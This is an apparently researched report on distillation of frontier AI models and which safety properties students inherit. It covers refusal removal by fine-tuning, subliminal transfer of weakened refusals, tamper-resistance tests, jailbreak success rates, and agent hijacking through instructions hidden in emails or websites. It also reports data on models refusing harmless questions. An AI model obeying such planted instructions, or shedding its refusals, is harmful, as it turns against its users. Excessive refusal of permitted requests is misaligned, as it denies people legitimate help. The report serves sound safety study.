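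Whether a student can overtake its teacher depends on the training that follows imitation. Imitation alone pulls the student towards the teacher's probabilities, including its mistakes. Filtering out wrong answers can raise the student above the teacher's average. Reinforcement learning isn't limited by the teacher's ability, because it rewards correct answers whether or not the teacher could have found them. In the experiments by Javaheri and colleagues, the smallest Qwen student still finished at 41.6 percent, compared with 64.6 percent for its teacher.

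A company that relies on copying can give its model a new capability only after someone else has built a model that has it. Epoch AI argues that many of the most notable innovations in AI have come from the developers with the most computing power, and it sees no reason to expect developers with less to find new ones much faster.

### What the exchanges would cost

Distillation would be attractive even if it transferred only a little, provided that it was cheap enough. The main cost of buying answers is

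cost = number of exchanges × tokens per exchange × price per token.

Anthropic listed Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models in the alleged Alibaba campaign, at $25 per million output tokens and $5 per million input tokens. If an average answer is 2,000 tokens long, the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February would contain 32 billion output tokens, costing $0.8 million. The 151 million exchanges that it attributes to Alibaba would contain 302 billion output tokens, costing about $7.6 million.

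That is a lot of text by the standards of public research. OpenThoughts 3, a reasoning dataset from 2025, has 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*. The February total would be about three times as large, and the Alibaba total 30 times as large.

OpenThoughts 3 also has more than 8,000 tokens per prompt, so 2,000 may be too low for exchanges that include full reasoning. In agentic work, input could cost more than output because each request may include long files and a record of earlier steps. The table shows how much these assumptions matter.

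| Exchanges | Output at 2,000 tokens each | Output at 8,000 tokens each | Extra for 20,000 input tokens each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 million | $0.8 million | $3.2 million | $1.6 million |
| 151 million | $7.6 million | $30.2 million | $15.1 million |

Discounts for repeated input would lower these totals, as would the cheaper access sold by proxy services. A copier using stolen credentials might pay almost nothing.

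RAND gives the cost of training GPT-4 as $78 million, about ten times the $7.6 million estimate and about 100 times the $0.8 million one. On the highest assumptions in the table, however, the Alibaba exchanges would cost about $45 million, more than half the cost of training GPT-4. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments, which is less than the $7.6 million estimate for data alone.

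None of these comparisons shows how much the copier saves. The answers do not replace a training run, since the copier still needs a base model and the computing power to fine-tune it, but they may replace research. IAPS estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic have spent over $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024, far more than any figure in the table. How much of that research a copier can skip depends on how much capability the answers transfer, which the cost estimate doesn't measure.

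### What would settle the dispute

The most direct evidence would be a developer's own training records. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Alibaba's records would show how much of the training data came from Claude, and perhaps how trial versions trained without it scored. Developers routinely run such tests to decide which data to keep, but Alibaba has little reason to publish the results.

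Anthropic could do the next best thing, because the exchanges passed through its servers. It could train three copies of a strong open-weight model with the same reinforcement learning. Beforehand, the first copy would get no distilled data, the second would train on answers from an open-weight teacher, and the third would train on the exchanges that the accused developer collected. The second copy is important because a developer that lost access to Claude could use an open-weight teacher instead. Lambert observes in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to remove the need for Claude or GPT. If the second and third copies scored about the same, Claude's answers would have given the developer little that it could not get from a model it could legally download.

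The experiment should also test skills that the exchanges did not cover, to check Anthropic's claim that gains spread. *ReAD* (2026) uses a suitable design. It distils one capability at a time, with budgets of 20, 80 or 150 million tokens, and then measures how the student's scores on all the others change.

Cutting off Chinese developers' access would be a cruder test. Interconnected, a newsletter on technology in China and the United States, predicts that losing distillation would be a temporary setback that hurt independent developers most and large technology companies least. Anthropic later accused one of those large companies, Alibaba, of the biggest distillation campaign on record, though heavy use doesn't prove dependence. If better defences shut out every Chinese developer and the seven-month lag barely changed over the next year or two, it would be hard to argue that distillation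 was the main reason the gap had narrowed. A longer lag would be harder to interpret, because the United States is also tightening its chip controls, which could slow Chinese developers too.

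## Which safety properties a student learns from its teacher

In February 2026, Anthropic said that distilled copies of Claude were unlikely to keep its safeguards. In September it said that the safeguards "do not transfer". It published no experiments to support either statement. Other researchers have run many experiments, mostly on models with 14 billion weights or fewer, and their results depend on which safety property they measured.

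A safe model refuses harmful requests, avoids abusive and prejudiced language, admits when it doesn't know something, and keeps to its rules when a user tries to trick it. It may also have hidden dispositions, tendencies that don't show in ordinary conversation. Anthropic's claim is trivially true of external safeguards, but a student could learn any of these properties from a teacher's text.

### What the collected answers can teach

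A student learns the behavior in the teacher's collected answers. If every prompt was about programming, the training data contains no requests for help with a weapon, so the student will respond to such requests much as it did before, apart from any side effects of the training.

The student's starting point therefore matters as much as its teacher. A chat model that has been through safety training can lose much more of its tendency to refuse requests than a base model, which seldom refuses any.

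A copier could collect refusals by sending harmful requests, but has little reason to. The teacher also refuses some harmless requests by mistake, but a copier who keeps only working programs and correct solutions discards those refusals along with the wrong answers. Copiers probably filter this way, though none of the accused Chinese developers has published its filtering rules.

Copiers may still want to teach a student to avoid particular subjects. Anthropic reported in February that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thought DeepSeek was probably training its own models to avoid those subjects. If so, DeepSeek used Claude to teach a kind of avoidance that Anthropic had not trained into Claude.

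### Tone and harmlessness

Tone should be the easiest property to copy, because every answer displays it. Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up its style without much of its knowledge. These models also wrote less toxic text than their base models.

Later results are less clear-cut. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families. It grouped the reasoning models by whether they were trained through distillation, fine-tuning on reasoning traces or reinforcement learning. The models in the fine-tuning group, such as s1.1, also learned from a stronger model's reasoning, so they count as distilled.

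| Measure | Ordinary chat models | Fine-tuned on traces | Distilled from a reasoning model | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity score | 17.7% | 41.9% | 20.3% | 31.4% |
| Stereotyped answers | 4.9% | 4.5% | 10.5% | 14.4% |
| Harmless ethics questions refused | 0.5% | 82.7% | 32.0% | 15.8% |
| Questions about events after training declined | 24.5% | 77.4% | 8.2% | 16.7% |

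The distilled group includes DeepSeek's R1 students, which were hardly more toxic than the chat models, even though DeepSeek lists only the largest of its six students as built on a chat model. The others started from base models and probably learned most of their politeness from R1's examples, which included ordinary writing and question-answering as well as maths. The s1.1 models were trained on only 1,000 reasoning problems, from which a model can learn little about tone.

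However, the trace-tuned models' high toxicity may have another cause. They refused most harmless ethics questions and got almost no factual questions right, so the training seems to have damaged them generally.

Distillation also had mixed effects on the other kinds of harm. The distilled models gave about twice as many stereotyped answers as the chat models, but leaked private information less often. When the prompt included examples of refusing to reveal personal details, the distilled models leaked them 5 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for the chat models.

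### Harmless data can weaken refusals

According to Kini and colleagues, Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning a safety-trained model can compromise its safety even when nobody intends harm. Distillation is usually a form of fine-tuning, so it should carry the same risk.

The cleanest test comes from Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. They took three small chat models that already refused most harmful requests and distilled a larger model of the same family into each, using a public set of about 15,000 harmless instructions. Half of the training signal came from the answers in the dataset and half from the teacher's probabilities. They also fine-tuned each student on the same data without a teacher. The table shows how often each version complied with harmful requests on two standard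 benchmarks.

| Student | Test | Before | Same data, no teacher | Distilled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, 3 billion weights | HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Llama, 3 billion weights | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% |
| Gemma, 2 billion weights | HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma, 2 billion weights | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen, 3 billion weights | HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |
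| Qwen, 3 billion weights | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% |

Distillation weakened refusals in all six comparisons, although the data contained nothing harmful and the teachers had safety training. But refusals weakened about as much when the Qwen student was trained without a teacher, and the same was true of the Gemma student on SORRY-Bench. In those cases the further training caused the loss, and the teacher did not prevent it. Distillation was clearly worse than training without a teacher only for the Llama and Gemma students on HarmBench.

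The format of the training text mattered a great deal. Text for chat models normally includes special markers that separate the user's words from the model's. When Budathoki and colleagues left these markers out of training, the Gemma student complied with only 19.2 percent of the SORRY-Bench requests. On HarmBench, the Qwen student stayed at its original level, but the Llama student still got much worse, at 29.8 percent. All three also gained less in ordinary usefulness than when they were trained with the markers.

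The figures from Budathoki and colleagues suggest that the damage depends on the student's and teacher's formats together, although the researchers attribute it mainly to the student's. The Gemma student complied with 18.3 percent of SORRY-Bench requests when the markers were only in its own input, and 16.9 percent when they were only in the teacher's. When they were in both, as they normally would be when a developer distils a chat model, it complied with 51.4 percent.

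Fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes does almost no damage to a model's refusals. As a control in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two chat models on their own answers to up to 1,000 harmless prompts. Out of 100 harmful requests, one model complied with 1 before the fine-tuning and 2 after it, and the other with 4 before and 6 after. Training a model on its own answers changes it little, whereas training it on another model's answers moves it further from the state in which it learned to refuse.

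### The R1 students

DeepSeek's R1 students are much closer to what a commercial copier would build. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), a study from the telecoms company China Unicom, compared all six with the corresponding chat models on risky questions in Chinese.

| Student | Refused, chat model | Refused, R1 student | Harmful answers, chat model | Harmful answers, R1 student |
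| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 1.5B | 59.0% | 59.0% | 15.8% | 7.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 64.2% | 60.5% | 7.1% | 3.0% |
| Llama 8B | 60.7% | 59.4% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 63.9% | 59.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 63.7% | 62.9% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Llama 70B | 52.5% | 55.1% | 6.9% | 3.5% |

Four students refused less often than the chat models, but four gave fewer harmful answers. A model can do both by answering a risky question in a harmless way. The two students that became more harmful were those whose chat versions had given no harmful answers.

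Kini and colleagues found that, on prompts written to provoke harmful answers, 80 percent of the chat models' responses were safe, compared with 20 percent of the distilled models'. The contrast with the Chinese results suggests that the R1 students learned to handle plainly worded questions but not hostile ones.

Neither study shows that distillation removed refusals. Five of the six students never had the chat models' safety training, so they may never have learned to refuse. The risk of misuse is the same either way, but the remedy differs, because a developer can't preserve refusals that a model never had and must add them instead.

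### Distilling refusals on purpose

A developer can add refusals to a model by training it on those of a safer model, but Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* that this can make the model less safe. They sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini, then fine-tuned three open-weight chat models on its replies. On a separate test of 3,150 harmful prompts, o1-mini gave unsafe answers to 3.1 percent.

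| Student | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion weights | 5.7% | 8.3% |

The change for Llama was too small to distinguish from chance, but the other two students reliably became less safe after training on safe replies.

The most likely explanation is that many of the replies were not plain refusals. A model classed 57 percent of them as simple refusals and 33 percent as borderline, meaning that o1-mini engaged with a sensitive subject while staying within its rules. A small student can easily learn to engage with such subjects without learning the limits. Removing the borderline replies reversed the decline in two of the three students. The training also lowered all three students' scores on school maths problems by 5 to 8 points, so some of the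 lost safety may have been part of a more general loss.

Other attempts have worked better. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports a 25.3 percent safety gain for an R1 student that learned from the answers of Qwen3-8B, a model from a different developer. The student's reasoning got worse, as it did in every pairing of different model families the researchers tried. The paper's own method avoids most of this loss by having a model write its own refusals. The researchers add an instruction to refuse, discard any unsafe replies and fine-tune the model on the rest.

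*Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes several other methods meant to teach refusal without harming reasoning. SafeChain, for example, distils a stronger model's reasoning about safety as well as its refusals. Training on short, standard refusals also teaches a model to refuse, but can weaken its reasoning considerably.

A student does not always copy its teacher's excessive refusals either. In *SafeSteer* (2026), researchers altered the teacher's internal activity to make it refuse, and it refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. Its students became safer but remained willing to answer harmless requests.

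*On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) uses two teachers to repair a model that has stopped refusing harmful requests. The student learns from the original, safe model on harmful prompts and from the damaged model on ordinary tasks, so that it keeps any skills the damaged model gained. The method requires the original model's probabilities, which the model's owner has but an API customer usually can't get in full.

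The China Unicom team used a simpler repair, fine-tuning R1 and all six students on about 50,000 examples that mixed safety instructions with reasoning. The refusal rate rose by 18.4 points and the rate of harmful answers fell by 1.5 points, with no significant loss of reasoning ability. A company able to distil a frontier model could afford to do the same. If its model still answers dangerous requests, the company either chose not to train it to refuse them or did not train it well.

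### Honesty and resistance to manipulation

Honesty is likely to transfer poorly, because whether a confident answer is honest depends on whether the speaker has the knowledge to support it. If the teacher answers an obscure question correctly and the student lacks the knowledge, the example trains the student to give confident answers without it. Alpaca, a cheap imitation built at Stanford in 2023, made things up more often than the OpenAI model it had learned from.

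The best recent evidence is in the last row of Kini and colleagues' results. They asked models about events from late 2025, after the models' training data ended, so the honest response was usually to decline. The distilled models declined 8 percent of the time and the chat models 25 percent. The models fine-tuned on traces declined far more often, but they also declined 74 percent of questions about 2023, which they had a better chance of answering. These results don't measure deception, where a model knows the truth and says something else.

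Resistance to manipulation appears to be shallow in R1 students. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that whether the 8-billion-weight Llama student refused depended largely on the opening sentence of its reasoning. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, the decision developed more gradually over the whole reasoning trace. The researchers suggest that a student may imitate the form of deliberation without fully deliberating. They offer this only as a possible cause, since the two models differ in many other ways.

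Later safety training helps more with direct requests than with disguised ones. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student that had received extra safety training. Both refused every harmful request that a long document stated outright, but they were less reliable when they had to infer the harmful aim from scattered pieces. The training also raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts from 1.6 percent to 36 percent in one version and 41 percent in the other.

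*DART* (2026) supports the same conclusion. The study distilled a teacher's reasoning about when it is appropriate to treat demographic groups differently. The student learned to reason about such cases but not the limits that kept the teacher's answers safe, so the study had to add a separate stage of auditing and repair. The paper hypothesizes that distillation may transfer explicit knowledge but lose unstated constraints.

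### Subliminal learning

So far a student has learned only what its examples display. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an exception, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment as follows:

1. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as cats.
2. They had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers, a task that has nothing to do with animals.
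3. They discarded any reply that contained anything except numbers and separators, and kept 10,000 examples.
4. They fine-tuned a student on those examples. The student was a fresh copy of the same model and never saw the instruction about cats.
5. They asked the student for its favourite animal.

The student named the teacher's animal more often than it had before. Nobody reading the training data could have found the preference in it.

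The effect depends on the student and teacher starting from the same or nearly the same weights. A toy model with two weights, u and v, shows why. Suppose its score for some number is u + v, its score for "cat" is v, and both weights start at zero in the teacher and the student. Raising the teacher's v to 1 gives it a preference for cats and also raises its number score to 1. The student is then trained only to match that number score. Training raises both of its weights equally until each is 0.5, so its score for "cat" is also 0.5, half the teacher's, even though its training data never mentioned cats.

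A student with a different design computes the number score from u and a third weight, w. It matches the teacher's numbers by raising u and w to 0.5 each. Its score for "cat" still depends only on v, so that score stays at zero.

The same reasoning works for a large model, provided that the changes are small. Let d be the list of weight changes that gave the teacher its trait, and let M be the table of how much each number-related output changes with each weight. The trait shifts the teacher's outputs by Md. Under the usual squared-error training, the student's first step changes its weights in proportion to MᵀMd. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

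d · (MᵀMd) = |Md|² ≥ 0.

The overlap can't be negative, so a student with the same starting weights moves towards the teacher's trait or not at all. A student with different starting weights has a different table in place of the first M, so the overlap could just as well be negative. The inequality doesn't determine how strong the trait will become, which has to be measured in experiments.

Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They mostly used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The addition's rank determines its size. For a 3,584 by 3,584 table of weights, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts about 12.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 trains about 57,000.

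When a Qwen student was trained on a teacher that had a preference for wolves, the rate at which it named wolves rose from 8.9 percent to 50.4 percent at LoRA rank 32, but only to 10.3 percent at rank 512. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also largely disappeared when the student's system prompt at test time differed from the one used in training, and with no system prompt the rank-32 student named wolves 12.9 percent of the time. Gemma 3 models showed the effect, but Llama 3.1 did not.

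The title of their paper claims slightly more than this. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect most reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models, so outsiders can't tell whether those results also depended on LoRA.

### Weakened refusals as a hidden trait

König and colleagues tested whether weakened refusals could spread in the same way as a harmless trait like a love of wolves. A single direction in a chat model's internal numbers largely controls whether it refuses. The researchers made two teachers less likely to refuse by pushing them away from that direction with varying strength. The teachers then answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and the researchers trained a student copy of the same model on each set of answers. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each teacher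 and student complied with.

| Push away from refusing | Llama 2 teacher | Llama 2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

Transfer here is the student's increase divided by the teacher's increase. For Qwen at the strongest push, this is (60 − 6) / (92 − 4), or about 0.61. The Llama student refused nearly as often as before until its teacher had almost stopped refusing.

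This is good evidence that a damaged teacher can damage a student through harmless conversations, but weaker evidence that the signal is hidden. The students trained on full written answers, so they may have learned from something visible, such as fewer warnings or a more eager tone. König and colleagues also say that a proper control would push the teachers in random directions, which might weaken refusals too. König and colleagues used LoRA at rank 16, within the range where Nief and colleagues found the strongest effects.

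Subliminal learning should matter very little when a company distils Claude into a model built on the company's own base model. Hidden dispositions in Claude, good or bad, would be unlikely to reach Alibaba's Qwen or Moonshot's Kimi through unrelated text. Visible habits could still transfer, since any student can imitate what it reads. The risk is greater for a developer that distils one of its own models into another from the same family, and for anyone who trains a copy of an open-weight model on the outputs of an altered version of it.

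### Abilities removed from the teacher

Instead of relying on refusals, a model's owner can try to remove a dangerous ability from the model. Researchers call this unlearning. Current methods mostly suppress the ability, and a few steps of further training bring it back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked whether a student would inherit the suppressed ability.

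The researchers began with a small model that had learned English and Korean, and a second that had learned only English. They trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically, then did the same with a new model that started from random weights. They then trained the formerly bilingual model and the new model on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model recovered its Korean quickly, while the new one learned it about as slowly as the English-only model did. Two models can thus behave alike while one still has an ability the other lacks.

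The result largely held when the teacher was a bilingual model whose Korean had been suppressed, which is closer to what an owner would have. It also held for a model whose multiplication and division had been suppressed, although one of the three unlearning methods worked less well there. In each case the fresh student could still learn the missing skill, but almost from scratch.

Training a new student takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues also tried partly scrambling the suppressed model's weights and then repairing the model by distillation. At its strongest setting, this method gave as much protection as retraining on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80 percent of the compute. They then applied a milder version to Gemma-2-2B and tested it on knowledge relevant to biological weapons and hacking. The model resisted relearning better than before, but its score on a general knowledge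 test fell by 4.9 percent.

A distiller therefore gets less than someone who steals the weights. Stolen weights still contain the suppressed abilities, which the thief can revive, but a student trained from scratch on the teacher's answers doesn't learn them. Companies such as Alibaba, however, start from models already trained on much of the web, so removing an ability from Claude doesn't remove it from Alibaba's Qwen.

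### Dangerous abilities from harmless exchanges

In its September report, Anthropic disputes a similar argument, that Claude's refusals should keep dangerous knowledge from a distiller because answers Claude never gives can't become training examples. Anthropic argues that general reasoning ability improves performance on nearly every task, including dangerous ones that the distiller's exchanges with Claude hardly touch.

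Independent researchers don't appear to have published a direct test of this claim, and Anthropic has released no scores from its own experiments.

| Property | What the experiments found | Strength of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals, after distillation on harmless data | Students that already refuse harmful requests often lose some of that habit, in several cases just as much without a teacher | Strong for small chat models; thin for large ones |
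| Refusals, distilled on purpose | They can transfer, but sometimes make the student less safe or worse at reasoning | Moderate, with conflicting results |
| Tone and harmlessness | Politeness tends to transfer; stereotyping can increase | Moderate |
| Honesty | Distilled models answered more questions about events they could not know of | Weak; no direct test of deception |
| Resistance to manipulation | R1 students handle direct requests better than disguised or hostile ones | Weak to moderate; mostly one family of students |
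| Hidden dispositions | They can pass between copies of the same model, but not reliably | Moderate for shared starting weights; weak for different ones |
| Abilities removed from the teacher | A student that starts from random weights doesn't inherit them and relearns them slowly | Moderate; small models only |
| Dangerous abilities, from harmless exchanges | Anthropic reports that they can increase | Weak; no published scores |
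| External safeguards | They can't transfer through text | Certain, and needs no experiment |

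## How safe stolen and suspected copies are

A stolen model has the same weights as the original, so at first it behaves just as the original would on a server with no external safeguards. A model allegedly distilled from another is harder to judge. Outsiders can test how safe it is, but a poor result doesn't show that distillation caused it.

### Stolen weights before and after retraining

Researchers don't appear to have published a study of a stolen frontier model, but the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has tested something close to one. In July 2026 it reported on the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) says the versions tested kept their trained-in safety but had no external safeguards. One benchmark, ExploitBench, gives a model known flaws in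 Chrome's JavaScript engine and scores how powerful an attack the model can build from each. Mythos Preview earned 57 percent of the available points, GPT-5.5 41 percent and Opus 4.8 38 percent.

Safety training evidently did not stop these models from doing dangerous technical work in a test setting. A stolen copy would have the same abilities, and the thief could remove any remaining refusals.

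Refusals are easy to remove because they are a small, late addition to a model. Pre-training supplies the knowledge, and safety training mostly teaches the model when to withhold it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues that describes fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that survive it. A few harmful examples can be enough to suppress refusals, and methods such as LoRA need little computing.

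In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how harmful 21 open-weight models could be made, including versions of Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Mistral's models. They altered each model in nine ways and ran 40 trials of each method to find the most effective settings. For each model, they then picked the most harmful version that had lost no more than 10 percent of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. An automatic grader scored that version's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. All 21 models scored above 0.74.

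The limit on lost ability matters because a badly damaged model may agree to everything and still be useless to a criminal. However, convincing answers may still be wrong, and the 21 models had at most eight billion weights each, far fewer than a frontier model. Retraining removed the safeguards of the Llama models too, although they had been through substantial safety training. Whether a model's maker distilled it therefore makes little difference to its safety once its holder is willing to retrain it.

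### Safety that survives retraining

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) describes an early attempt to make safeguards harder to remove. The method, TAR, simulates retraining attacks during training so that the model learns to withstand them. The researchers attacked their models with 26 retraining set-ups in biology and 24 each in chemistry and hacking. The attacks ran for 500 steps by default, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples. Most of the attacks defeated older safeguards. TAR held up better, but its protection varied when the attacker used LoRA-style methods or made adjustments of an unfamiliar size.

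Defences have done less well in tests by outsiders. Hossain and colleagues included a TAR model and four other hardened versions of Llama 3 among their 21, and all five failed. They also cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that researchers often report defences lasting thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while the best last only several hundred when somebody else attacks them. A thief may try attacks that the researchers did not think of when testing their own defence.

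O'Brien and colleagues instead kept the dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which came to about 8 percent of documents in the main phase of training and 9 percent in a final phase. A milder filter used a small language model to identify harmless biology among these documents and keep it in the final phase.

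The filtered models did no worse on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times what safeguards added after pre-training could withstand.

This is the strongest result so far against someone who holds the weights, but the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood retraining combined with information supplied this way. Their longest attack also used only about one token for every 1,800 in the model's original training, and a group capable of stealing frontier weights could probably run a longer one. Filtering is also likely to work less well for hacking than for biology, because a developer can hardly leave programming out of the training data the way it can leave out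 papers on dangerous viruses.

The owner of a closed model has a commercial reason not to filter biological knowledge out of it, since legitimate biologists may pay for that knowledge. The owner can instead keep the knowledge in the model and filter what users send and receive, but someone who steals the model can run it without that filter.

### Tests of DeepSeek's models

In the weeks after DeepSeek released R1, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on it. Fortune (2025) reported that R1 blocked none of them.

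CAISI published a broader evaluation in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks that also covered general capability. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8 percent.

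CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a website, to make the agent act against its user. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those built on the American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

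The jailbreak gap is very large. The hijacking result is harder to interpret because a ratio of 12 could mean 60 percent against 5 percent or 6 percent against 0.5 percent.

CAISI has an interest in the outcome of its tests. The Commerce Secretary, who oversees it, presented the results as showing that "American AI dominates". A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but that the results were then held up for months because the Commerce Department's leaders were indecisive. Political influence over publication makes tests by other organisations more valuable, though it doesn't make CAISI's figures wrong.

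One such test supports CAISI's finding about jailbreaks. In *Security Stress Test*, a study for the research organisation FAR.AI, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) asked DeepSeek V4 Pro for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request, but three types of jailbreak succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time, and it lost almost none of its ability in biology, chemistry or programming. The quickest took about 15 minutes because the researchers could reuse, unchanged, a jailbreak published for an earlier DeepSeek model.

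China Unicom got mixed results when it tested the models DeepSeek distilled from R1. These tests provide little evidence about distilling an American model, because R1 is DeepSeek's own model.

CAISI has since evaluated V4 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, but its published summaries contain no results on harmful requests. CAISI (2026) found that V4 Pro trailed the leading American models by about eight months in capability.

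### Tests of GLM and Kimi

Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, is the strongest evidence that some suspected copies have meaningful safeguards. Even when CAISI selected the most effective of 31 published hijacking attacks for each situation, it never hijacked the model. When CAISI used software to design new attacks, GLM-5.2 withstood more of them than other open-weight models did, though fewer than the closed American models.

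GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 published jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of ten exploit-building tasks that had no openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones.

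Two weeks later, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or attack networks. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, but it was easier than a real one because the network had no active defenders.

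On average, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps, and the most capable American models, again without their external safeguards, completed 28.5. Someone who stole one of those models would have a more dangerous hacking tool than someone who downloaded Kimi K3.

### Why weak safeguards don't prove distillation

Anthropic and the US government have accused all three developers of distillation. A weak safeguard in one of their models could result from distillation, but the developer may also have spent little on safety, faced different legal duties, or released the model's weights and so been unable to enforce safeguards outside the model.

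CAISI's method explains part of the gap. In the safeguard tests it reported in July 2026, it ran the American models with their external safeguards on, as the public gets them, and the Chinese models from downloaded weights without any, as a company hosting its own copy might. This is a fair comparison for someone choosing between products, but it can't show which developer trained its model better. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* says CAISI also used locally run weights in 2025. That evaluation would have been more informative with a separate jailbreak score for gpt-oss, which also has open weights, but CAISI's summary gives only one figure for the American models.

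Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's own API, so open release can't explain the FAR.AI results. DeepSeek could have added filters there, as American companies do, but either it had none or they failed. This suggests that DeepSeek had put less money or effort into such protection, or that nobody required it.

Legal duties and official expectations seem to influence what Chinese models say. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions about 26 percent of the time in Chinese but 7 percent in English. Moonshot may have trained the model to meet expectations in China, although Chinese training text could have had the same effect. We can't infer from either explanation how much Chinese law requires developers to do about weapons or hacking.

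GLM-5.2's better results count against the idea that distillation always ruins safeguards, but only if Z.ai used distillation to train it. Anthropic dates Z.ai's use of Claude to 17 days in June and July 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, so at least part of that use came too late to affect the model. The joint American advisory also accuses Z.ai, but the accusation doesn't establish how much distilled data went into GLM-5.2.

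Some AI experts also doubt the White House's claim that Moonshot built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable, according to Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI*.

### Comparisons that could separate the causes

| Comparison | What it keeps roughly the same | What could still mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One base model, trained with and without a teacher's answers | Everything except the distilled data | A small test may not predict what happens in a frontier model |
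| Distilled and undistilled models from one developer | Legal duties, release policy and perhaps budget | Outsiders may not know which models are undistilled |
| Accused and unaccused developers with similar budgets in one country | Legal duties and spending | An unaccused developer may have distilled without anyone noticing |
| Distilled open-weight models from China and the United States | Distillation and open release | Budgets and safety training differ |
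| The same weights with and without the provider's filters | All the training | The result concerns external safeguards only |

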